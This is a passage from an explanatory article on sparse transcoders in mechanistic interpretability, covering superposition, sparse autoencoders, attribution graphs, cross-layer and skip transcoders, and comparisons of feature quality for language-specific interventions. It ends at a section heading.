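# Sparse transcoders for language-specific features and the precision of interventions

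## Activations, features and what counts as language-specific

A sparse transcoder is an auxiliary neural network trained to imitate one part of a large language model. It represents that part's computation as a few active features, each ideally standing for something a person could name. The full set of features is called a dictionary, and it can cover everything the model handles or only one language, such as German or Python. The question for interventions is whether a dictionary learned for a single language can locate a concept well enough for someone to change that concept inside the model and little else.

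The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by their internal computations. Much of the answer depends on how a language model stores information, which is not neatly organized.

### The residual stream, the MLP layer and the neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token position, a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, the open Google model that Qian and Scherrer (2026) examine in *Language Defaults Before Content*, this vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 blocks. Each block contains an attention component, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on every position separately. Both components add their output to the vector. In the notation of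 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified,

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this additivity as central because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate components. Additivity also makes editing simple in principle, since researchers can subtract a contribution or add a vector of their own and let the rest of the model run.

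The MLP layer itself has the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a much wider hidden layer. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each hidden number separately; in the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the hidden layer is a neuron. Its row of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_2$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream when active. Many newer models use a gated version of this formula, in which neurons play much the same role.

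Neurons are better candidates for individual study than the 2,560 entries of the residual stream, because nothing makes one axis of the residual stream more meaningful than any other direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random invertible transformation to such a vector, undo it in the weights that follow, and obtain an identical model with entirely different coordinates. In the hidden layer, the function $\sigma$ treats each axis separately, which breaks this symmetry and somewhat favors aligning concepts with single neurons.

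### Many concepts in few dimensions

Individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron from earlier work on a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a polysemantic neuron must respond strongly to at least two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour on both. Silencing such a neuron to stop a model from writing Korean could also damage its citations.

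The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that partly overlaps with the others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks trained on synthetic data. Each network had to compress a long list of concept strengths into a short vector, then recover the list by taking the dot product of that vector with each concept's direction and applying a ReLU.

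Take three concepts and only two dimensions. When the concepts are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the three directions represent German text, Korean text and academic citation. If only German is present, at strength 1, the vector is $(1, 0)$ and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If German and Korean are both present, the vectors add up to $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and each is recovered at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and all three outputs are zero. The scheme works as long as concepts seldom occur together,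 which is why sparsity matters. In another of the toy experiments, with five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important when all five were common. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon.

The triangle also shows that an edit can have side effects even when it uses exactly the right direction. If only Korean is present and someone adds the German direction at full strength, the Korean reading drops from 1 to $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The overlap between the two directions is part of the model's geometry, so no dictionary can remove it. Real models have thousands of dimensions, where a very large number of directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two concepts should be much smaller, though not necessarily zero.

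Concepts probably don't overlap at random. In the toy networks, concepts that always appeared together had perpendicular directions when there was room, while those that never appeared together had opposite directions. If large models behave similarly, concepts from different languages are good candidates for overlap because they rarely appear in the same sentence. The neuron that responds to both Korean and HTTP requests is consistent with this explanation, but a single neuron is weak evidence.

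Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks carries over to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every concept. Whether or not superposition is the explanation, a neuron often doesn't reliably indicate a single concept, and changing it often affects other concepts too.

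### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to directions, and only a few are active at once, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt. It takes a raw activation vector $x$, for example a residual-stream vector or the output of an MLP layer, and rebuilds it in two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

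The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Ideally the penalty would be on the number of active features, but that count provides almost no gradient for training, so the classic design penalises the sum of their activations instead. The autoencoder could then lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the columns at length one. The penalty still tends to push activations below their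 proper values, and two popular variants avoid this problem. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

The literature uses "feature" both for a concept inside the model and for the dictionary unit meant to match it. From here on, it means the dictionary unit, and whether that unit matches a concept is always an open question. Barez and colleagues list several ways the match can fail. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of features may almost never activate. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate where a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" does not activate on "short". In the same way, a feature for German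 could fail to activate on the German words that have their own features.

Reconstruction is also incomplete. The true vector is $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Editing the features does not change $\varepsilon$, so any part of a concept contained in the error remains after the edit.

A transcoder is built much like an SAE but, as Dunefsky and colleagues describe it, has a different training target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

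### Three meanings of "language-specific"

A language-specific feature is one that is active mainly on text in one natural or programming language. This definition specifies when the feature fires but not what it represents, which could be the language of the text, a concept that belongs to that language, or the language in which the model is about to write. A prompt that asks for a French translation of a German sentence separates the first possibility from the last, because the text to be translated is German and the output should be French.

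**Language identity.** A feature of this kind indicates that a text is in German, for example, or that code is in Python. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for such features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, using SAEs on the outputs of its MLP layers. They measured how often each feature was active in each of 15 languages and kept the 540, out of roughly two million, whose activity was concentrated in one language. Counting which of these features fire on a text identifies its language nearly as well as fastText, a standard language classifier.

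It is less certain what those features respond to. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) transliterated Hindi and other languages into Latin letters and repeated the search on the same sentences. In Llama 3.2 1B, the native and romanised versions of a language activated largely separate sets of neurons and SAE features, with an overlap typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The romanised sets hardly overlapped with the English ones either. A "Hindi" feature may therefore respond more to the Devanagari script than to the language. Script cannot explain every language-specific feature, because German and French share an alphabet and still have separate features, but letter patterns and common words might account for much of the rest.

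The evidence on programming languages concerns neurons. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs (2025)* reports that models trained on code have some neurons specialised for individual programming languages and others that matter for code in general. It tests the specialisation by ablation, removing a unit to see what depends on it. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models (2025)* found neurons in Llama 3.1 specific to most of the languages it studied, but none for Java or C#, which align closely with other programming languages. Some languages may therefore have no features of their own for a dictionary to find.

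A feature that fired on a concept found in only one language would be language-specific in a much narrower sense than one that fired on everything in that language. Two hypothetical examples are a feature for Mandarin classifiers and a feature for C++ templates. Mandarin requires a classifier between a numeral and a noun, so "three books" is *sān běn shū*, where *běn* is the classifier for bound volumes. C++ templates are functions or classes that a programmer writes once with the data type left open. Even these examples may not meet the narrower requirement, because Japanese and Thai also have classifiers and Java's generics serve some of the same purposes as templates, so a model might well use one feature across several languages.

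There is good evidence that models share grammatical features across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23, then selected the 32 features that most influenced a classifier for each grammatical concept in each language. Up to half of these features were shared between languages, and one ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. A model may well process the plural of a German noun using features that it also uses for French.

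Two Korean features reported by Andrylie and colleagues come closest to a concept bound to one language. Their interpretations centre on King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet. The selection rule gives reason to doubt those labels, because it kept only features that were active on more than a tenth of the tokens, and in at least 98% of the examples, for some language. A feature that fires in nearly every Korean example cannot be about King Sejong alone, and the label describes only its strongest activations. The same rule would almost certainly discard a true classifier feature, since classifiers make up far less than a tenth of Chinese text.

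A model's output language can differ from the language of its prompt, as when it answers an English question in French or ports a Python function to Rust. Qian and Scherrer traced where in the model this choice happens during translation. They took the residual-stream vector at the last position of a prompt that the model translated well and copied it into a prompt that it translated badly, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layers 15 to 16 switched the output to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the signal carried none of the sentence's content. Content began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a particular language other than English came only at layer 24.

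In their SAE results, no set of sparse features reproduced the early switch to English, although a single direction in the raw activations did. Sparse features clearly showed the later distinction between related target languages, but changing it at the same position did not change the language of the output, so a feature can indicate that language without controlling it.

Most studies concern language identity or the choice of output language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), for instance, trains multilingual SAEs to steer the output language, which means changing it by altering activations while the model runs. Parallel texts and automatic language detectors make language identity and output language easy to study, whereas a concept peculiar to one language needs its own test material. The opening question, which is about changing a concept, therefore has the least direct evidence.

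Intervention precision is how little an intervention changes apart from its target, compared with other interventions that have the same effect on that target. What should stay unchanged depends on the kind of feature. For example, an edit to the output language should preserve the answer's meaning, while an edit to C++ templates should preserve the rest of the model's C++, which is harder than preserving its Python.

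## How a transcoder is built and trained

A transcoder has one hidden layer, like the MLP layer it imitates, but its hidden layer is far wider. The hidden units are the features, and nearly all of them have zero activation on any given token.

### From input to loss

To collect training data, researchers run the language model on ordinary text and record two vectors at every token position: the vector $x$ that enters an MLP layer, and the vector $\text{MLP}(x)$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. The transcoder receives only $x$ and computes

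$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The formulas have the same form as the sparse autoencoder's. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$ of feature $i$, whose dot product with $x$, plus a bias, determines the activation $z_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder vector $d_i$. Dunefsky and colleagues train this network with the loss

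$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

which changes only the transcoder's weights and leaves the language model as it was.

A toy case with three features and vectors of length two shows the arithmetic. Let the encoder vectors be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the decoder vectors $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and all biases zero. For the input $x = (2,1)$, the three dot products are $2$, $1$ and $-1$. The ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so $z = (2,1,0)$ and the output is

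$$2\,(0,1) + 1\,(1,0) = (1,2).$$

If the real MLP layer produces $(1, 2.5)$, the squared error is $0.25$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and the loss is $0.55$. Raising the first activation to $2.5$ would make the output perfect, but the loss is lowest at $2.45$, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the error shrinks. The same penalty also pulls activations down in autoencoders.

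The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. With $k = 2$ nothing changes in the example. With $k = 1$ only the first feature remains, the output is $(0,2)$, and the squared error rises to $1.25$. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) chose TopK in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* because it sets the sparsity directly, with no $\lambda$ to tune. They tried 32, 64 and 128 active features. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, regardless of how much the MLP layer does there.

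### Reading and writing directions

In this example, a sparse autoencoder on the MLP layer's input would have to reproduce $(2,1)$, and one on the output would have to reproduce $(1, 2.5)$. In both cases, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors refer to the same activation, so the feature describes a state of the model. In a transcoder, the encoder vector refers to the MLP layer's input and the decoder vector to its output. The first feature above responds to the first coordinate of the input and changes the second coordinate of the output.

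As a hypothetical example, a transcoder feature in a real model might read a German conjunction such as *weil* ("because") and write a direction that makes a verb more likely at the end of the clause. An autoencoder before the layer could have a feature for the conjunction, and one after the layer could have a feature for the expected verb, but neither would contain the link between the two features.

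Researchers can inspect a feature's encoder and decoder vectors without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of the encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", pieces of mostly Polish surnames. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a similar test to the decoder vector and list the output tokens that a feature directly makes more or less likely.

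For a language-specific feature, the two lists could help separate the language of the input text from the language of the output. A feature that German tokens activate is a better candidate for controlling translation if it promotes French tokens than if it promotes German ones. But neither list accounts for the layers in between, so the encoder list is probably most informative in early layers and the decoder list in late ones.

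### How one feature contributes to another

The separate directions also make it possible to calculate how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one. Take feature $i$ in layer $l$ and feature $j$ in a later layer $l'$. Leaving out its bias, and provided that it is active, feature $j$ has the activation $e_j \cdot x'$, where $x'$ is the vector entering the later MLP layer. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so $x'$ is a sum, and one of its terms is the output of the MLP layer at $l$. That term contributes $e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x)$. If the transcoder is a good enough imitation, it can stand in for the MLP layer, and apart from a constant

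$$e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i \underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}.$$

Each term in the sum is the attribution of one earlier feature. The term's second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

Suppose a later feature has the encoder vector $(0.5, 1)$. Its dot products with the three decoder vectors of the toy transcoder are $1$, $0.5$ and $1.1$. On the input above, the three contributions are $2 \times 1 = 2$, $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $0 \times 1.1 = 0$, which sum to $2.5$. The third feature has the strongest connection but contributes nothing because it is inactive on this input. On a different text, it could contribute the most. The real MLP output $(1, 2.5)$ would have contributed $3$, and the difference of $0.5$ comes from the reconstruction error.

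Autoencoder features don't allow this split when an MLP layer lies between them. Suppose one autoencoder feature measures German text, with activation $g$, another measures questions, with activation $q$, and a neuron in the MLP layer computes $\text{ReLU}(g + q - 1)$. Raising $g$ from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron at zero in a statement, where $q = 0$, but raises it from 0 to 1 in a question, where $q = 1$. The German feature therefore has no fixed effect on whatever follows the neuron. Real autoencoder features are usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can still change a feature and measure the effect on one input, or average the effect over many inputs. But as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, a measurement on one input doesn't describe the layer's general behavior, and an average doesn't show what happened on a particular input.

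A transcoder can learn a single feature that combines $g$ and $q$ with a bias of $-1$. The feature's activation then includes the nonlinearity, and its output is that activation multiplied by a fixed direction.

The formula covers only the direct route from one feature to another. An earlier feature can also act through features in the layers between, which have their own thresholds. Models also rescale the residual stream before each MLP layer by a factor that varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant that they estimate from the activations. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of contributions at a position because it multiplies them all equally. If the two features are at different token positions, the contribution must pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by an attention score that depends on the prompt.

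The fixed term can also be misleading on its own. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that connections read from the weights alone are often harder to interpret than connections on a particular prompt, because of interference between weights. This is expected under superposition, since a Korean feature and a German feature could have a large dot product because their directions overlap, even if they are never active on the same text.

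### Attribution graphs

Researchers can use these contributions to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on one prompt lead to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues first build a version of the model for that prompt alone. They replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, add back the reconstruction error as a separate term, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is linear apart from the features' thresholds, so each feature's activation before its threshold is the sum of the contributions entering it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) use the same construction on image-generation models and note that the sum also shows what kept an inactive feature below its threshold.

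The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the weakest. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

An identical output doesn't guarantee that the graph shows the mechanism the model used, so Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. They report broad agreement, with some deviations.

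A larger gap is that the graph can't show what determines where the model attends, because the attention patterns are frozen. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends. The same problem would arise for a language feature that worked by directing attention. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who turned the method into an open library, *circuit-tracer*, add that the graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes.

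### The skip transcoder

Sparsity limits what a transcoder can imitate. With $k$ features active, its output can vary in at most $k$ directions until the set of active features changes. A ReLU MLP layer also behaves linearly as long as the same neurons stay on, but it usually has many more neurons on at once and so can vary in many more directions. Paulo and colleagues add a linear path that runs past the features:

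$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

Training starts with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every input. In a test on Pythia 160M, a small research model, the transcoders had 32,768 features, 32 of them active. Replacing the MLP layer with an ordinary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, while using one with the skip path raised it by 0.73%.

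At a residual-stream width of 4,096, the extra matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds about 17 million parameters to a transcoder that, with 131,072 features, already has over a billion. Whatever passes through this matrix is harder to interpret because it isn't divided into features, and Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of that path to future work. If part of a German-specific computation is roughly linear, the skip path may carry it, and switching off the German features would then leave that part active.

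### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder belongs to one layer, so a signal that several layers reinforce needs a feature in each of them. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define the activations at layer $\ell$ and the reconstruction of its MLP output $y^{\ell}$ as

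$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

They train all layers together on

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one. Including the length of that vector in the penalty serves the same purpose as fixing the decoder columns at length one in an autoencoder. The tanh function levels off, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

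A CLT makes the graph simpler because one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. If many layers of a model represent that a text is German, a CLT could represent this once, and an editor would have one feature to change instead of one per layer. However, the CLT's imitation of the model is still far from complete. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, without correcting for reconstruction error. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which were chosen to exclude cases where the original model predicted the next token very easily or got it wrong.

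CLTs need a much larger decoder than per-layer transcoders. In a 32-layer model, a first-layer feature needs 32 decoder vectors and a last-layer feature needs one, for an average of 16.5. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, training a CLT with two million features on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate that five million features and three billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. But CLTs need fewer features to reach a given quality, and with the same training compute they did as well as per-layer transcoders or better.

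A less visible drawback of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is that it may skip steps in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model that computes Boolean functions in known steps. A CLT trained on this model could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that gave the same result, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour. If the CLT's dictionary omits an intermediate step, researchers cannot use the dictionary to edit that step.

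### A recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each of the 32 MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream. TopK keeps 128 of them active on each token, about one in a thousand. The encoder and decoder together have about 1.07 billion parameters per layer, so the full set has about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model itself.

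Zhao and colleagues trained on a 10-billion-token subset of RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web pages, making four passes over it on 32 Nvidia H200 processors. They discarded the activations of the special token that begins each sequence because these made training unstable. They fixed the decoder vectors at length one and used a small additional loss term to revive any feature that had stayed inactive for 10 million tokens. The loss improved little after about 4,000 steps.

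They describe the training target as the MLP layer's output in the main text, but as the residual stream after the MLP layer in the appendix. A transcoder trained to predict the residual stream must also pass $x$ through to the output, which uses up features. Paulo and colleagues point out that a skip transcoder avoids this, because adding the identity matrix to its linear path copies $x$ directly.

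Zhao and colleagues also tested whether training on text closer to the intended use would help. They further trained the same transcoders on a million real chatbot conversations, then measured how well a classifier could detect faulty reasoning steps from the attribution graphs the transcoders produced. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score went from 75.9 to 76.0 on Boolean logic, from 92.5 to 91.4 on arithmetic and from 70.2 to 72.0 on school mathematics problems. The extra training brought no consistent gain, but this result is weak evidence about domain-specific transcoders because chat covers many subjects and the test involved no interventions.

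The table compares this recipe with those of two earlier studies.

| Study | Model | Features per layer | Active features | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and 1.4B | 24,576 to 65,536 | Varies with $\lambda$ | 60 million tokens of OpenWebText |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 8 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2 |
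| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 131,072 | 128 | 10 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2, four passes |

### Open transcoders and their languages

Few researchers need to train a set of transcoders from scratch, because many are free to download. The list on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page includes per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. BluelightAI, an interpretability company, has released CLTs for Qwen-3, and Zhao and colleagues have published theirs too.

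*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive collection, with skip transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 model sizes, along with autoencoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists CLTs for only the two smallest models and describes a training penalty against features that fire very often. A feature for language identity fires on most tokens of its language, so if that language makes up much of the training text, the penalty may suppress the feature or split it into several.

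The number of languages these dictionaries cover depends on their training text, and the documented corpora are narrow. OpenWebText is almost entirely English. RedPajama-V2 consists of web pages in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Zhao and colleagues describe their subset of it only as high-quality and give no breakdown by language. RedPajama-V2 also has no dedicated collection of source code, so it includes only the code that appears on web pages. Transcoders trained on it were probably exposed to very little Korean or Hindi, even where the language model handles both. The CLTs in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) are an exception because they were built to study several languages in one model.

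PyPI's list doesn't name the training corpora, so it doesn't help someone choose a set for a particular language. A direct check is to run translations of the same sentences through the model and compare the reconstruction error across languages. If the error is much larger on Korean than on English, the set is a poor choice for editing Korean.

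## Whether transcoder features are better units than neurons or autoencoder features

A language model already has neurons, whereas transcoders have to be trained, and a full set can have several times as many parameters as the model itself. Training them is worthwhile only if their features are easier to understand than neurons, closer to what the model computes, or more specific. Autoencoders need about as many parameters as transcoders, so the choice between those two depends only on the quality of their features.

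### Scores for interpretability and accuracy

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both at layer 15 of Pythia 410M. They looked at the text that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing which features came from which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to mean much in samples of this size. Sixteen of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features.

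Dunefsky and colleagues also tested accuracy by replacing an MLP layer's output with the transcoder's or autoencoder's approximation and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. On GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, transcoders did as well as or better than autoencoders of equal sparsity, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, they chose the learning rate by testing only transcoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have matched them.

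Paulo and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which let them score about 500 features per dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B generated a description of each feature from 40 passages that activated it, some strongly and some weakly. They then tested the same model in two ways, using only that description. In detection, it predicted whether the feature was active anywhere in a new passage. In fuzzing, it predicted whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The table gives results for autoencoders and skip transcoders with 32 active features.

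| Model | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Detection scores showed the same ranking. The fuzzing gap is smallest on the largest model, but four models from three families are too few to establish a trend. Paulo and colleagues scored transcoders without the skip path only on Pythia 160M. These were nearly as interpretable as skip transcoders, at 85.4%, but raised the model's loss by 1.23%, more than the autoencoder did. With 64 active features the difference was larger, at 1.46% against the autoencoder's 0.79%. On this evidence, the gain in accuracy depends on the skip path rather than on the features.

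Some of the interpretability gap may also come from a difference in what the encoders take as input. Both tests depend only on when a feature is active, which its encoder determines. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, the autoencoder's encoder takes the MLP layer's output, while the transcoder's takes the layer's input. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training the autoencoder for their blind test on MLP inputs, and they found almost no difference in interpretability.

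Paulo and colleagues also found that feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in autoencoders. They did not test steering.

### A model whose units are known

A feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it, and different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of an ordinary language model, so there is nothing to check a dictionary against. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model whose correct units are known in advance.

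Their model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active contribute on any token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

The output is therefore a weighted sum of eight known columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, which Korznikov and colleagues call value vectors. The neurons are also interpretable. In a description test where guessing scores 0.5, these neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. For example, one neuron is active when a character learns a lesson at the end of a story.

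Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 features with eight active, so that either could in principle match the true neurons. The transcoder's reconstruction error, relative to the size of the true output, was 0.01 and the autoencoder's was 0.038. To measure how well each dictionary had found the true value vectors $v_i$, they took the most similar decoder vector $d_j$ for each one and averaged the similarities:

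$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, d_j).$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. The ranking stayed the same with 4 or 16 active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, each tested over three training runs.

This is surprising because the autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder must predict that vector from a different one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an autoencoder can learn any directions that reconstruct the output well, including ones the model never uses. A transcoder must also reproduce how the output depends on the input, which rules out many of those directions.

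Even so, a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. If someone edited the model along a vector at that angle to the intended direction, about half of the edit's squared length would lie outside that direction.

The test also favours transcoders, because the true units are individual neurons and the transcoder has almost the same form as the layer it imitates. In an ordinary model, the relevant concepts may be spread over many neurons. Korznikov and colleagues created this situation in a second experiment by training a dense MLP layer with only 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. A typical neuron in the dense layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. Recovering the original 8,192 neurons from this compressed layer would be a much harder and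 more relevant test of a transcoder.

### A fairer test for neurons

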